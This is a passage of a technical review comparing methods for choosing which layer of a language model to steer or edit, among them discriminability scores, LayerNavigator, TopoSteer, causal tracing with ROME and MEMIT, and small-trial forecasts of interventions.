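The top prediction should also beat a random block and a fixed choice, such as the three middle layers, on questions not used to select a block. If duplication changes the result on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points with 250 questions and 1 point with 1,000. A rough first version needs no new sweep, since Broadway published the results for all 117 blocks in Qwen3-8B. Someone could compute CircuitProbe's score for each block and check whether it predicts the gains, although a 17-question reasoning test would reveal only a strong relationship.

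## Choosing a steering layer without testing every layer

The best layer for a steering vector differs between behaviours and models, so researchers usually look for it with a layer sweep. Several scores are meant to replace most of that sweep, much as CircuitProbe tries to predict which layers to repeat. The evidence for these scores is better than for CircuitProbe, because researchers have compared them with a full search or with random layers.

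### What a layer sweep costs

A sweep has to vary the strength as well as the layer, because a vector that has no effect at one strength may work at another and ruin the text at a third. Hundia and colleagues tested five strengths at each of 22 layers, which took 110 runs per behaviour.

When the model only has to pick A or B, a run takes little compute because each of the 50 validation questions needs a single predicted token. A run with open-ended answers takes much more, because the model generates 32 full responses and another language model grades each one for the behaviour and for fluency. A full sweep produces 3,520 responses for one behaviour in one model.

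Searching in two steps can save runs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first tries every layer at strengths of −1 and 1, then tries nine strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers centred on the best one. In a 32-layer model this takes 118 steered runs, compared with 256 for the full grid. The search could miss a layer that only works at a higher strength, or a second good region far from the first.

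Raj chooses the layer only by its effect on the behaviour, then limits the steering strength so that accuracy on three general benchmarks falls by no more than a set amount. When that amount was one percentage point, 37.5% of the selected settings held up on new data for both the behaviour and the benchmarks, compared with 72.7% when it was three points. A different layer might have changed the behaviour almost as much with less damage, but this procedure would not find it. Most of the scores below have the same limitation.

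### The discriminability index

The discriminability index, $d'$, measures how well a layer separates examples of a behaviour from counterexamples. The steering vector $v_\ell$ runs from the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. Every activation $a$ has a position along that line:

$$\kappa_a = 2\,\frac{(a-\mu)\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, so the averages lie at −1 and +1. The index divides the distance between them by the typical spread within each group:

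$$d' = \frac{\left|\text{mean}(\kappa^+) - \text{mean}(\kappa^-)\right|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\text{var}(\kappa^+) + \text{var}(\kappa^-)\right)}}$$

Stretching or shrinking the line does not change $d'$, so the invented example below uses unscaled positions.

| | Flattering answers | Other answers | Distance between averages | Typical spread | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 6, 7, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 5 | 1.58 | 3.2 |
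| Layer B | 12, 16, 24, 28 | 2, 6, 14, 18 | 10 | 6.32 | 1.6 |

The steering vector is twice as long at layer B, but the two groups overlap there, so layer A gets the higher score.

Computing $d'$ needs no extra passes through the model, because the same activations give the steering vector. That convenience has a drawback, which is that the same examples both define the line and measure the separation along it. Suppose the activations were pure noise, spread equally over the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, with arbitrary labels. With 128 pairs, the number in the open-ended experiments, chance differences between the averages would still give

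$$d' \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4096}{128}} = 8$$

Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes the effect smaller. But that number changes with depth, so $d'$ could be inflated more at some layers than at others. Measuring $d'$ on pairs not used to build the vector would remove the inflation.

### Steering at the highest-scoring layers

Hundia and colleagues tested the index on five behaviours: sycophancy, survival instinct, preference for short-term rewards, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They compared the best layer from the full sweep with the layer that had the highest $d'$, and with the best of the three layers that had the highest $d'$. For each choice they calculated how much of the possible improvement it recovered:

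$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy at chosen layer} - \text{unsteered accuracy}}{\text{accuracy at best layer} - \text{unsteered accuracy}}$$

Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the model picks the answer that shows the behaviour. For hallucination in Llama, accuracy was 36% without steering, 48% at the top layer, 66% with the top three and 80% at the best layer. The top layer recovered 27% of the best layer's gain over no steering, and the top three recovered 68%. Over all 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the median share recovered was much higher, at 83% for the top layer and 97% for the top three.

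In four of the 15 combinations, the top layer recovered less than 60% of the gain, which the medians don't show. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the top layer lowered the score from 86% to 82%, although the best layer raised it only to 88%. The test had 50 questions, so these are differences of one or two answers.

The top-layer rule still takes five runs, and the top-three rule takes 15. Both rules use validation questions with known answers, so someone who has only the contrasting examples can't apply either one in full.

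A more serious gap is that the comparison doesn't include random layers. The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, already a promising range, so even a random choice from it might do well. If half of the 22 layers worked about as well as the best one, three layers picked at random would include at least one of them 89% of the time. Showing what $d'$ adds would require comparing the top three layers with three random layers from the same range, using the same validation questions.

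The range also excludes more late layers in some models than in others. It leaves out roughly the last ten of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, but almost none of the late layers in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32.

### Steering open-ended answers

For open-ended answers, Hundia and colleagues used one system prompt asking for the behaviour and another asking for its opposite. They built steering vectors from three kinds of activation, and the usefulness of $d'$ depended on which one they used:

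| Activation used | Median recovered, top layer | Median recovered, top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Averaging over the response gave the most reliable layer choices, though not for every behaviour. For survival instinct in Llama, the three top-ranked layers raised the behaviour score from 0.23 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best layer raised it to 0.76.

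Vectors from the last token of the response were weaker, so recovering 90% of their best gain is a smaller improvement. In Qwen, they raised corrigibility from 0.44 to 0.60 at the top three layers, compared with 0.93 at the best layer. These scores come from 32 test prompts per behaviour and a single language-model judge, so small differences between layers are not very reliable.

### LayerNavigator and TopoSteer

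LayerNavigator, a 2025 method by Sun and colleagues, adds a second quantity to discriminability. As *TopoSteer* describes it, the score for a layer is

$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{B_\ell}{B_\ell + W_\ell}$$

where $B_\ell$ is the variation between the two groups along the steering direction and $W_\ell$ is the variation within them. The consistency term, $C_\ell$, concerns displacements. A displacement is the difference between the two activations in one pair of examples, and the steering vector is the average of all the displacements. $C_\ell$ is the average cosine similarity between the displacements and the steering vector, so it is high when the pairs agree on a direction.

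The discriminability term is closely related to $d'$. For two groups of equal size,

$$D_\ell = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}$$

which gives 0.71 for layer A in the earlier example and 0.38 for layer B. If both scores used the same activations, they would put the layers in the same order.

TopoSteer measures how widely the displacements spread out. It rescales each coordinate of the activations to a common variance, treats every displacement as a point, and finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight links that connects all the points. The score is the total length of the links. For points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the tree has links of length 3 and 4, so the score is 7. Adding the same vector to every point leaves the score at 7, while doubling the distances between them raises it to 14.

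This is why TopoSteer and discriminability can rank layers in opposite orders. Keep the two group averages fixed and multiply every example's deviation from its group average by $\sigma$. The tree length $\mathcal{L}$ and the discriminability then change as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}(\sigma) = \sigma\,\mathcal{L}(1), \qquad D(\sigma) = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2 W}$$

As $\sigma$ grows, the tree gets longer and discriminability falls. Starting from $B = 2.5$ and $W = 1$, doubling the deviations doubles the tree length and cuts $D$ from 0.71 to 0.38, but leaves the steering vector unchanged. This assumes that the rescaling stays fixed and nothing else changes. Real layers differ in many ways at once, so the two scores sometimes agree.

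It is unclear why more variation between examples should indicate a good layer for steering. The paper argues that the length of the displacements matters and that LayerNavigator discards it. But TopoSteer's score doesn't depend directly on the average displacement, which is the steering vector itself. If a layer's displacements averaged to zero, its steering vector would be zero, yet the layer could still get a high score. The rescaling makes this worse because, all else equal, greater separation between the groups lowers the score. Support for TopoSteer therefore has to come from its experiments.

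### TopoSteer against random layers

The experiments used five models and six persona tasks with yes-or-no answers, with about 700 example pairs per task. The researchers steered at one, two or three layers at once, always at a strength of 1. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigned to the answer matching the persona. The last column shows results for a variant that rescales every displacement to the same length before building the tree.

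| Model | Layers steered | Unsteered | Random | Discriminability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | Unit-length TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1 | 66.73 | 70.46 | 72.79 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| | 2 | | 75.40 | 79.71 | 81.38 | 81.38 | 81.38 |
| | 3 | | 73.44 | 77.03 | 75.12 | 80.49 | 77.40 |
| Llama 8B | 1 | 77.62 | 80.04 | 79.73 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| | 2 | | 83.83 | 81.70 | 84.87 | 84.26 | 87.09 |
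| | 3 | | 85.79 | 84.11 | 86.43 | 85.91 | 84.73 |
| Qwen 3B | 1 | 64.26 | 63.88 | 61.12 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| | 2 | | 61.96 | 59.63 | 64.16 | 60.90 | 77.63 |
| | 3 | | 61.55 | 56.41 | 66.20 | 61.07 | 79.71 |
| Qwen 7B | 1 | 85.24 | 85.58 | 85.91 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| | 2 | | 85.86 | 85.85 | 86.10 | 85.85 | 85.62 |
| | 3 | | 85.19 | 85.63 | 84.97 | 85.88 | 85.40 |
| Qwen 32B | 1 | 82.68 | 83.10 | 82.78 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |
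| | 2 | | 82.97 | 82.51 | 83.08 | 83.91 | 83.69 |
| | 3 | | 82.94 | 81.92 | 81.75 | 83.66 | 83.64 |
| Average | | 75.31 | 77.47 | 77.12 | 78.83 | 78.90 | 81.50 |

The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. But the main version of the score won seven, tied one and lost seven. The reported count matches the results of the unit-length variant alone, and also the results of taking the better version in each comparison. The paper's examples mix the two versions. The 71.77% result for Qwen 3B comes from the unit-length variant, while the 2.18-point gain for one layer in Llama 8B comes from the main version.

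Most of the 15 differences between TopoSteer's main version and LayerNavigator are also small. Only five exceed one percentage point, and three of those favour TopoSteer. When the researchers added layers one at a time and recalculated the scores after each addition, the main version won four of the ten comparisons that used two or three layers and lost six.

The unit-length variant has the best average, but without Qwen 3B its lead over LayerNavigator shrinks from 2.7 points to 0.5. For one Qwen 3B task with three steered layers, LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23 and the variant chose layers 33–35, at the end of the 36-layer model. The matching-answer probability was 52% with LayerNavigator's layers and 85% with the variant's. A fixed rule of steering the last few layers would have done just as well on this task, so the result doesn't show that the tree length was informative.

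Discriminability beat random selection in only five of the 15 comparisons and had a slightly lower average. This casts some doubt on $d'$, which is closely related. The results of Hundia and colleagues could still hold, because they tuned the strength at each layer, used other behaviours and excluded some layers in advance. But the comparison shows that groups of activations can separate well at a layer where steering works no better than at a random one. LayerNavigator beat random selection in 13 comparisons and the main version of TopoSteer did so in 12, although some of those wins were tiny.

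Using these scores instead of testing layers by steering may also save little time. The paper compares the main version of TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, which learns from steering trials which layers suit each input. W2S-Multi averaged 81.25% and took 15.9 minutes for all six tasks, while TopoSteer averaged 78.90% and took 8.4 minutes. Saving 7.5 minutes hardly justifies using a worse layer when answers are one word long. The saving would matter more if every trial required long responses and a judge.

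### Agreement between example vectors

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, score a layer by how well the displacements agree with one another. "Rank-1" steering means adding multiples of a single vector. For each concept, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything as cooking, they combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions. This gives $N = 500$ displacements per layer, which they measured at the last prompt token, before the model writes anything. After scaling each displacement to length 1, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

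$$\mathcal{A}(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \hat v_i^{\,\top} \hat v_j$$

A high score means that averaging the displacements cancels little of their length. The average of the 500 unit vectors has a length of roughly $\sqrt{\mathcal{A}}$, which is about 0.9 for a score of 0.81 and about 0.5 for a score of 0.25.

The team used the score to narrow a search rather than pick a single layer. They started with an adaptive search, in which earlier trials guide the choice of the next layer and strength, and then restricted it to the 15 layers with the highest alignment. They tested 20 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The Llama result is one of the few in this report from a model above 35 billion parameters.

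Without the alignment restriction, the search took an average of 13.7 trials to come within 5% of the best result it would find in 50 trials. With the restriction, it took 8.2, and the best result hardly changed. Much of the saving over a full sweep comes from the adaptive search, and the restriction removes another five or six trials. An engineer would not know at trial eight that the search was within 5% of its best result, and so would have to decide when to stop.

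These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the alignment score, because any restriction leaves fewer layers to search. The saving was largest in Llama 3.3 70B, where 15 layers are a much smaller share of the total than in Gemma 2 2B, which has only 26. A search restricted to the 15 middle layers would be a useful comparison.

The restriction noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale. Most of these failures occurred when alignment before the response and alignment during it followed unrelated patterns across the layers. Robertson and colleagues can detect this mismatch before steering, and they recommend searching more layers when it occurs.

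Alignment measures nearly the same thing as LayerNavigator's consistency term. If all the displacements had the same length, $C_\ell$ would be about $\sqrt{\mathcal{A}}$, and both would rank the layers identically. Unit-length TopoSteer tends to rank layers in the opposite order, because vectors that point in similar directions lie close together and make a short tree. It is strange that both high and low agreement in direction should predict good layers.

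The yes-or-no format may explain part of the conflict. In the TopoSteer experiments, the persona's answer is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest. Each displacement therefore includes the difference between the two words, with a sign that depends on the question. This splits the displacements into two clusters for a reason unrelated to the persona. Computing both scores on the same open-ended examples, then steering at the layers each one selects, would show which score is better for choosing a layer.

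### A fixed depth as a baseline

Any score for choosing layers should also beat a rule that ignores the behaviour, such as always using the layer five-eighths of the way through the model. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) tested this depth for detecting ten properties of prompts, including toxicity, sentiment and whether a request is harmful, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B.

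To compare models with different internal dimensions, they described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 300 reference prompts, which were the same for every model. They then trained classifiers on four of the families and tested them on the fifth. Using the same relative depth in every model gave these average results:

| Relative depth | 1/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 |
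|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.830 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.902 | 0.893 |

Using the layer 5/8 of the way through every model came within 0.003 AUROC of choosing a layer separately for each one. The separately chosen layers ranged from 3/8 of the way through in Llama to 6/8 in Qwen. On the harder task of identifying which of the ten properties a prompt had, the fixed depth was more accurate, at 74% compared with 70%. Any depth from half to seven-eighths worked almost as well as 5/8.

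However, a search for the best detection layer in each model might have beaten the fixed depth. Kim and Han instead chose each model's layer because the directions for each property were most similar across families there. They steered each model only at its own chosen layer, so the result doesn't show how well a fixed depth works for steering. The fixed depth is close to the two-thirds point where steering the answer overtook steering the prompt in the calendar experiments, but those experiments measured a different kind of steering.

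Using a fixed depth requires no computation to choose the layer and would be easy to add to any of these comparisons. In a 32-layer model, this means steering at layer 20 and using a few runs to choose the strength.

### Detecting a behaviour and changing it

Discriminability and $d'$ measure how easy it is to tell from a layer's activations whether a behaviour is present. As with a probe, a high score doesn't guarantee that changing the layer will change the behaviour. There is similar uncertainty when researchers locate a stored fact before editing the model's weights.

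Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, measured detection and intervention in ten models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks included telling male from female pronouns and identifying the language of a text. The detection score reflects how well a direction separates examples of a feature from other text. The intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when they push along the direction or against it. They limit how much the push may damage ordinary prediction.

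Ordinary steering vectors, built from differences in activations, detected features best. Vectors built from gradients had roughly twice the effect when added to the same residual stream. These gradients measure how a small change to each activation would affect the prediction of the target word. The strongest interventions also came from gradients but changed the model's weights. So the direction that best detects a feature is often not the most effective one for steering.

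The choice of layer mattered more consistently for detection than for intervention. The best single layer detected features better than all layers together in 84% of comparisons, while the differences for intervention were smaller and less systematic. This is only indirect evidence that the best layers for detection and intervention differ, because Drechsel and Herbold chose layers by their detection score and then used the same ones for intervention. The choice of layer does matter for some interventions, since gradient vectors in the residual stream lost most of their advantage when the researchers used all layers.

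Hundia and colleagues show more clearly that steering can work when $d'$ is low and detection is unreliable. After steering on the multiple-choice questions, they checked whether an answer's position along the steering line, $\kappa_a$, showed which option the model had chosen. It did so almost perfectly for three behaviours, whose highest $d'$ values were roughly 5 to 10. For survival instinct and sycophancy, whose highest values were only 1.7 to 2.5, it was nearly useless. Yet steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ raised survival-instinct answers in Qwen from 48% to 80%, matching the best layer in the sweep.

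For open-ended answers, the position was an unreliable guide to individual responses, whichever kind of vector was used. The index was still useful for choosing layers, particularly with vectors averaged over the response. An engineer who needs both a detector and a steering vector should test the layer separately for each.

### Taking a vector from one layer and adding it at another

All these scores rest on the assumption that a steering vector is added at the layer it came from. But a vector from layer 12 can also be added at layer 18, because every layer's residual stream has the same width. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied the two layers separately in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 steering targets such as mentioning dogs, using many emojis or refusing a request.

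Their main question was which text and which tokens should supply the vector. For each choice they searched over both layers and the strength, then recorded the best success rate. To count as a success, a response had to show the target and still be readable. The averages over the three models were:

| Text that supplies the vector | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 48% | 33% |
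| Prompt and an answer showing it | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Vectors taken from the answer alone were the weakest, although the answer is the clearest example of the behaviour. The best came from the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces the behaviour. This ranking held when the researchers chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. It also fits the poor results that Hundia and colleagues got from the last token of a response.

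Robertson and colleagues found that steering vectors work better when averaged over the response than when taken from the last prompt token, which they use only to score layers. This conflicts with the result above, but the two teams used different prompts and behaviours, so the best source for the vector may depend on the task.

Changing which activations a steering vector is built from can matter as much as changing the layer. Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for a behaviour, gave examples of it and stopped just before the next answer would show it. They subtracted the activation for the same final lines without the request or the examples, which removes what the model would have been about to write anyway. In Gemma, the success rate was 86% with this subtraction, compared with 29% for the plain average and 60% when subtracting activations for ordinary contrasting examples.

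The experiments compare sources, so they don't show how much Ye and colleagues gained by letting the layer that supplies the vector differ from the layer that receives it. With 22 possible layers for each and five strengths, a full search over both would take 2,420 runs per behaviour instead of 110. A score such as $d'$ could narrow down the layers that supply the vector, but it doesn't measure what happens when another layer receives it.

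## Editing the layers where a fact or a failure was located

A steering vector has to be added every time the model runs, so researchers who want to correct a false fact permanently usually change the weights instead. The best-known method for choosing which weights to change is causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

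### Tracing one fact

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", tracing takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The software stores the activation at every layer and token position and records the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
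3. In a restored run, the noise stays, but the software puts back the clean activation at one layer and one position. The later layers then run as usual.

The third kind of run is repeated for every layer and position. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, score each one by the share of the lost probability that it recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

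Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 80% in the clean run and 5% in the corrupted run. If restoring layer 6 at the last token of "Space Needle" raises it to 50%, the recovery is 45/75, or 60%.

Restoring the residual stream at layer 6 also restores everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. A high score shows that the information is present at layer 6, but an earlier layer may have supplied it. To separate the layers' contributions, researchers restore only the MLP or attention outputs. One layer's output is usually too small to recover the answer, so they restore about ten neighbouring layers at once. A peak at layer 10 then reflects the combined effect of restoring roughly layers 5 to 14.

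Traces averaged over many facts tend to show two peaks. One is at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, and comes mainly from the MLPs. The other is at the position where the model gives its answer, in the upper layers, and comes mainly from attention. The late peak is expected because the model's prediction is computed from that position. Meng and colleagues interpreted the early peak as the place where the model recalls the fact.

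### From the trace to the edit

They inferred that this was also the place to edit. Their method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v = Wk$. The key is the activation inside the MLP at the last subject token, and the value is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Rome, ROME first searches for a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". It then adds this matrix to $W$:

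$$\Delta = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k$ gives $v^* - Wk$, so the edited layer outputs exactly $v^*$ for this key. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and helps keep the outputs for other keys close to their original values. A later method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

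This formula does not depend on the trace. The same calculation works at any layer, and the search for $v^*$ optimizes for the output "Rome" wherever the edit is made. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They found that the layer where editing works best is largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identifies, according to Benz, Stöpler and colleagues in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (2026).

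Their result makes it worth writing out the argument from locating information to intervening there:

1. This layer carries the information, because a probe can read it there or because restoring the layer brings the answer back.
2. The model's output depends on the information at this layer.
3. Repeating the search for the same fact or failure leads to the same layers.
4. A change at these layers works better than a change elsewhere.
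5. A change at these layers leaves related knowledge and behaviour alone.

If all five premises hold, these are the layers to edit. Tracing directly supports premise 2, which a probe does not, because restoring activations changes the model's output. Hase and colleagues' finding counts against premise 4, and later studies give reasons to doubt that premise and the others.

### Rewording a fact

Benz and colleagues built a tool for tracing and editing facts interactively and used it to trace differently worded prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. If the trace finds where the model keeps a fact, the wording should make little difference. The peaks were:

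| Prompt | Expected answer | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |

This is weak evidence against premise 3, that repeating the search leads to the same layers. Benz and colleagues present these prompts as a case study, say that firm conclusions would need more work, and note that the traces tended to converge on a similar region. They also don't report how far the peak moves when the same prompt is traced again with new noise, so some of the spread may come from the noise rather than the wording. A range of eight layers is a problem for ROME, which edits a single layer, only if editing works noticeably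 better at one end of the range than at the other.

Another of their examples suggests that an edit may not need to target the layer the trace points to. They used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in the model from South Africa to Germany. The trace pointed to layer 7, but they edited layer 17, the software's default, and the edit worked. Editing layer 7 gave similar results.

The edited fact also appeared at an earlier layer than the original one. Before the edit, the logit lens showed the first sign of South Africa among the top ten tokens at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If ROME had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new one would probably have appeared at about the same depth. The edit seems instead to write a strong signal for "Germany" that later layers pass on. Many layers could carry such a signal, which would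 help explain why the traced layer has no special advantage. However, this evidence comes from a single example and relies on the logit lens.

### Tracing and editing in diffusion models

Park and Jo compared tracing and editing in masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, and every position can attend to the text on both sides. The main comparison paired two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with ordinary left-to-right models of the same depth, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

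All four models had the early MLP peak at the last subject token. The peak was lower in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence, so the diffusion models may spread recall over more layers and positions.

To compare tracing with editing, Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through each diffusion model, one layer at a time. At each position they edited 500 facts with MEMIT and measured how often the model generated the new answer. The rank correlation between editing success and the tracing score was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

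Faulty tracing doesn't seem to explain the low figure. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one that deletes MLP outputs, each had a correlation of 0.98 with the trace in Dream. Dream's tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing kept working over a much wider range. The best editing window, layers 4–7, still overlapped the traced region. An engineer who followed the trace would probably have made a successful edit, but would have been wrong to conclude that later layers were poor places to edit.

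So premise 4, that changing the located layers works better than changing others, holds well in LLaDA and poorly in Dream. The correlations come from overlapping windows in two models, and the traced and edited facts come from different datasets, so neither correlation should be taken as typical.

The trace can also be strongest at a token that is not the best one to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a much smaller diffusion model with 355 million parameters, the trace was strongest at the first subject token. Editing there succeeded for 62% of facts, compared with 91% at the last subject token. In the five other models in Park and Jo's additional tests, the trace was strongest at the last subject token.

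Even a well-placed edit can fail for reasons unrelated to location. The table shows the share of edits that succeeded when the new answer was one token or four tokens long:

| Model | Type | One token | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 98% | 89% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 92% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 100% | 95% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 97% | 34% |

The cause was that Park and Jo had searched for a value $v^*$ that predicted the whole answer while every answer position was still masked. During generation, the model fills in one token and then has to predict the rest from a partly completed answer, which the search had not covered. When they included partly completed answers in the search and kept the layers the same, success on four-token answers rose to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream.

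### Optimal edits at random attention heads

Researchers often take a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference by comparing the best edit they could make at the located place with the best they could make at random places. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads spread evenly across 32 layers. Following an earlier steering method, they located 16 heads using probes that distinguished true from false answers to questions about common misconceptions.

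Steering the located heads with ordinary steering vectors made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. It worked significantly better than steering 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. But the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations, so where a probe was inaccurate, the vector was probably noisy too. Steering a random head might therefore have failed because of its vector rather than its place in the model.

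Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads instead of calculating one from averages. The training made true answers more likely and false ones less likely. For a chosen set of heads $S$ in one layer, the edit is

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the layer's attention output, $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer, and $W_h$ converts the output of head $h$ into an addition to the residual stream. Training sets the directions $b_h$, which determine what the edit adds, and the vector $a$, which determines how strongly the edit adds it.

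At the 16 located heads, the trained edit did about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. It often did just as well at 16 random heads. The researchers then edited 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. For five of them, none of which had a high probing accuracy, editing the single head was as effective as training the whole model.

This is stronger evidence against premise 4 than the diffusion results because the comparison includes random locations and a near-optimal edit at each. Success at a located head is therefore only weak evidence that the head was special. Location may still matter, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not do as well, but the probes did not identify the heads that worked.

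The edits were also less local than the number of heads suggests. The strength $a \cdot o$ depends on every head in the layer, so even an edit that writes through one head can use information from the other 31. Sixteen random heads would usually fall in about 13 different layers, and the edit could use information from every head in those layers. The experiment covers one model and one behaviour, and it used probing to locate the heads, so it doesn't test causal tracing directly. The located heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank fixed answers.

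### Forecasting an intervention from a small trial

Even if a layer's location doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work, measurements of how clearly the layer represents something might still predict the intervention's effect. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared such measurements with trying a weak version of the intervention first, which takes little compute.

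They built 3,000 test cases from nine public question sets. Each case has three prompts about a target fact, three about related facts and four about general knowledge. For every prompt they compared a desired answer with a contrasting one:

$$m = \log p(\text{desired}) - \log p(\text{contrasting})$$

They then added a direction to the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B at layer 7 or 11 and recorded how much this margin changed. The directions included the usual difference between averages, several learned directions and a random one. They used strengths of ±0.1, ±0.25 and ±0.5.

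A change on the target prompts counted as an effect if it exceeded 0.175, a level that only 5% of the random directions reached. Similar thresholds defined damage to related facts and to general knowledge. An intervention was "clean" if it moved the target in the intended direction without crossing either damage threshold at the same strength.

The forecasting model had to predict eight outcomes, including whether an intervention would move the target, cause damage or be clean. To keep the trial separate from the test, Jing and colleagues used strengths of ±0.1 only to make the forecast and ±0.25 and ±0.5 only to define the outcomes. For example, if a strength of 0.1 raised the margin by 0.08, a proportional response would raise it by 0.20 at 0.25, so the forecast would be that the target moves. The measurements at 0.25 and 0.5 then show whether it did. They also kept all the data from each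 case in either training or testing, so the forecasting model couldn't learn the answer from another intervention on the same fact.

The forecast began with the model's unsteered margins and simple descriptions of each case. The researchers then added what they call static localisation, which covers how well the layer separates the two kinds of example, how sensitive the prediction is to the layer and how well different directions agree. Finally they added the small trial. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the eight outcomes:

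| Model | Starting score | Added by localisation | Added by small trial | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.686 | 0.002 | 0.161 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.621 | 0.013 | 0.171 | 0.805 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.164 | 0.801 |

The researchers entered localisation into the forecasting model first, so it got credit for any variation that both kinds of evidence could explain, but it still added almost nothing. The result for Qwen3-1.7B barely changed when they tested on datasets or subject areas that the forecasting model hadn't seen. This undermines premise 5, because knowing how clearly a layer represents a fact did not help predict whether changing that layer would leave related facts unchanged. It also weakens premise 4, because the same measurements did not predict whether the target would change.

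Part of the trial's success is unsurprising, because the trial and the test used the same prompts, layer and direction, and differed only in strength. If a model's response is roughly proportional to strength, its response to a weak intervention will predict its response to a stronger one. For damage to related facts, the response at strength 0.1, without any trained forecasting model, scored 0.840, compared with 0.858 for the full forecast. The results show that the trial predicts the effects of stronger interventions on the same prompts, but not that it predicts the effects on new wordings of the same fact.

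The comparison also covers only two layers per model, and the researchers had picked layers 7 and 11 of Qwen3-1.7B because their margins responded strongly to steering. Localisation scores might be more useful for ruling out bad layers than for comparing two good ones. Most of the interventions were also weak. At layer 7, the best type of direction moved the target in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions.

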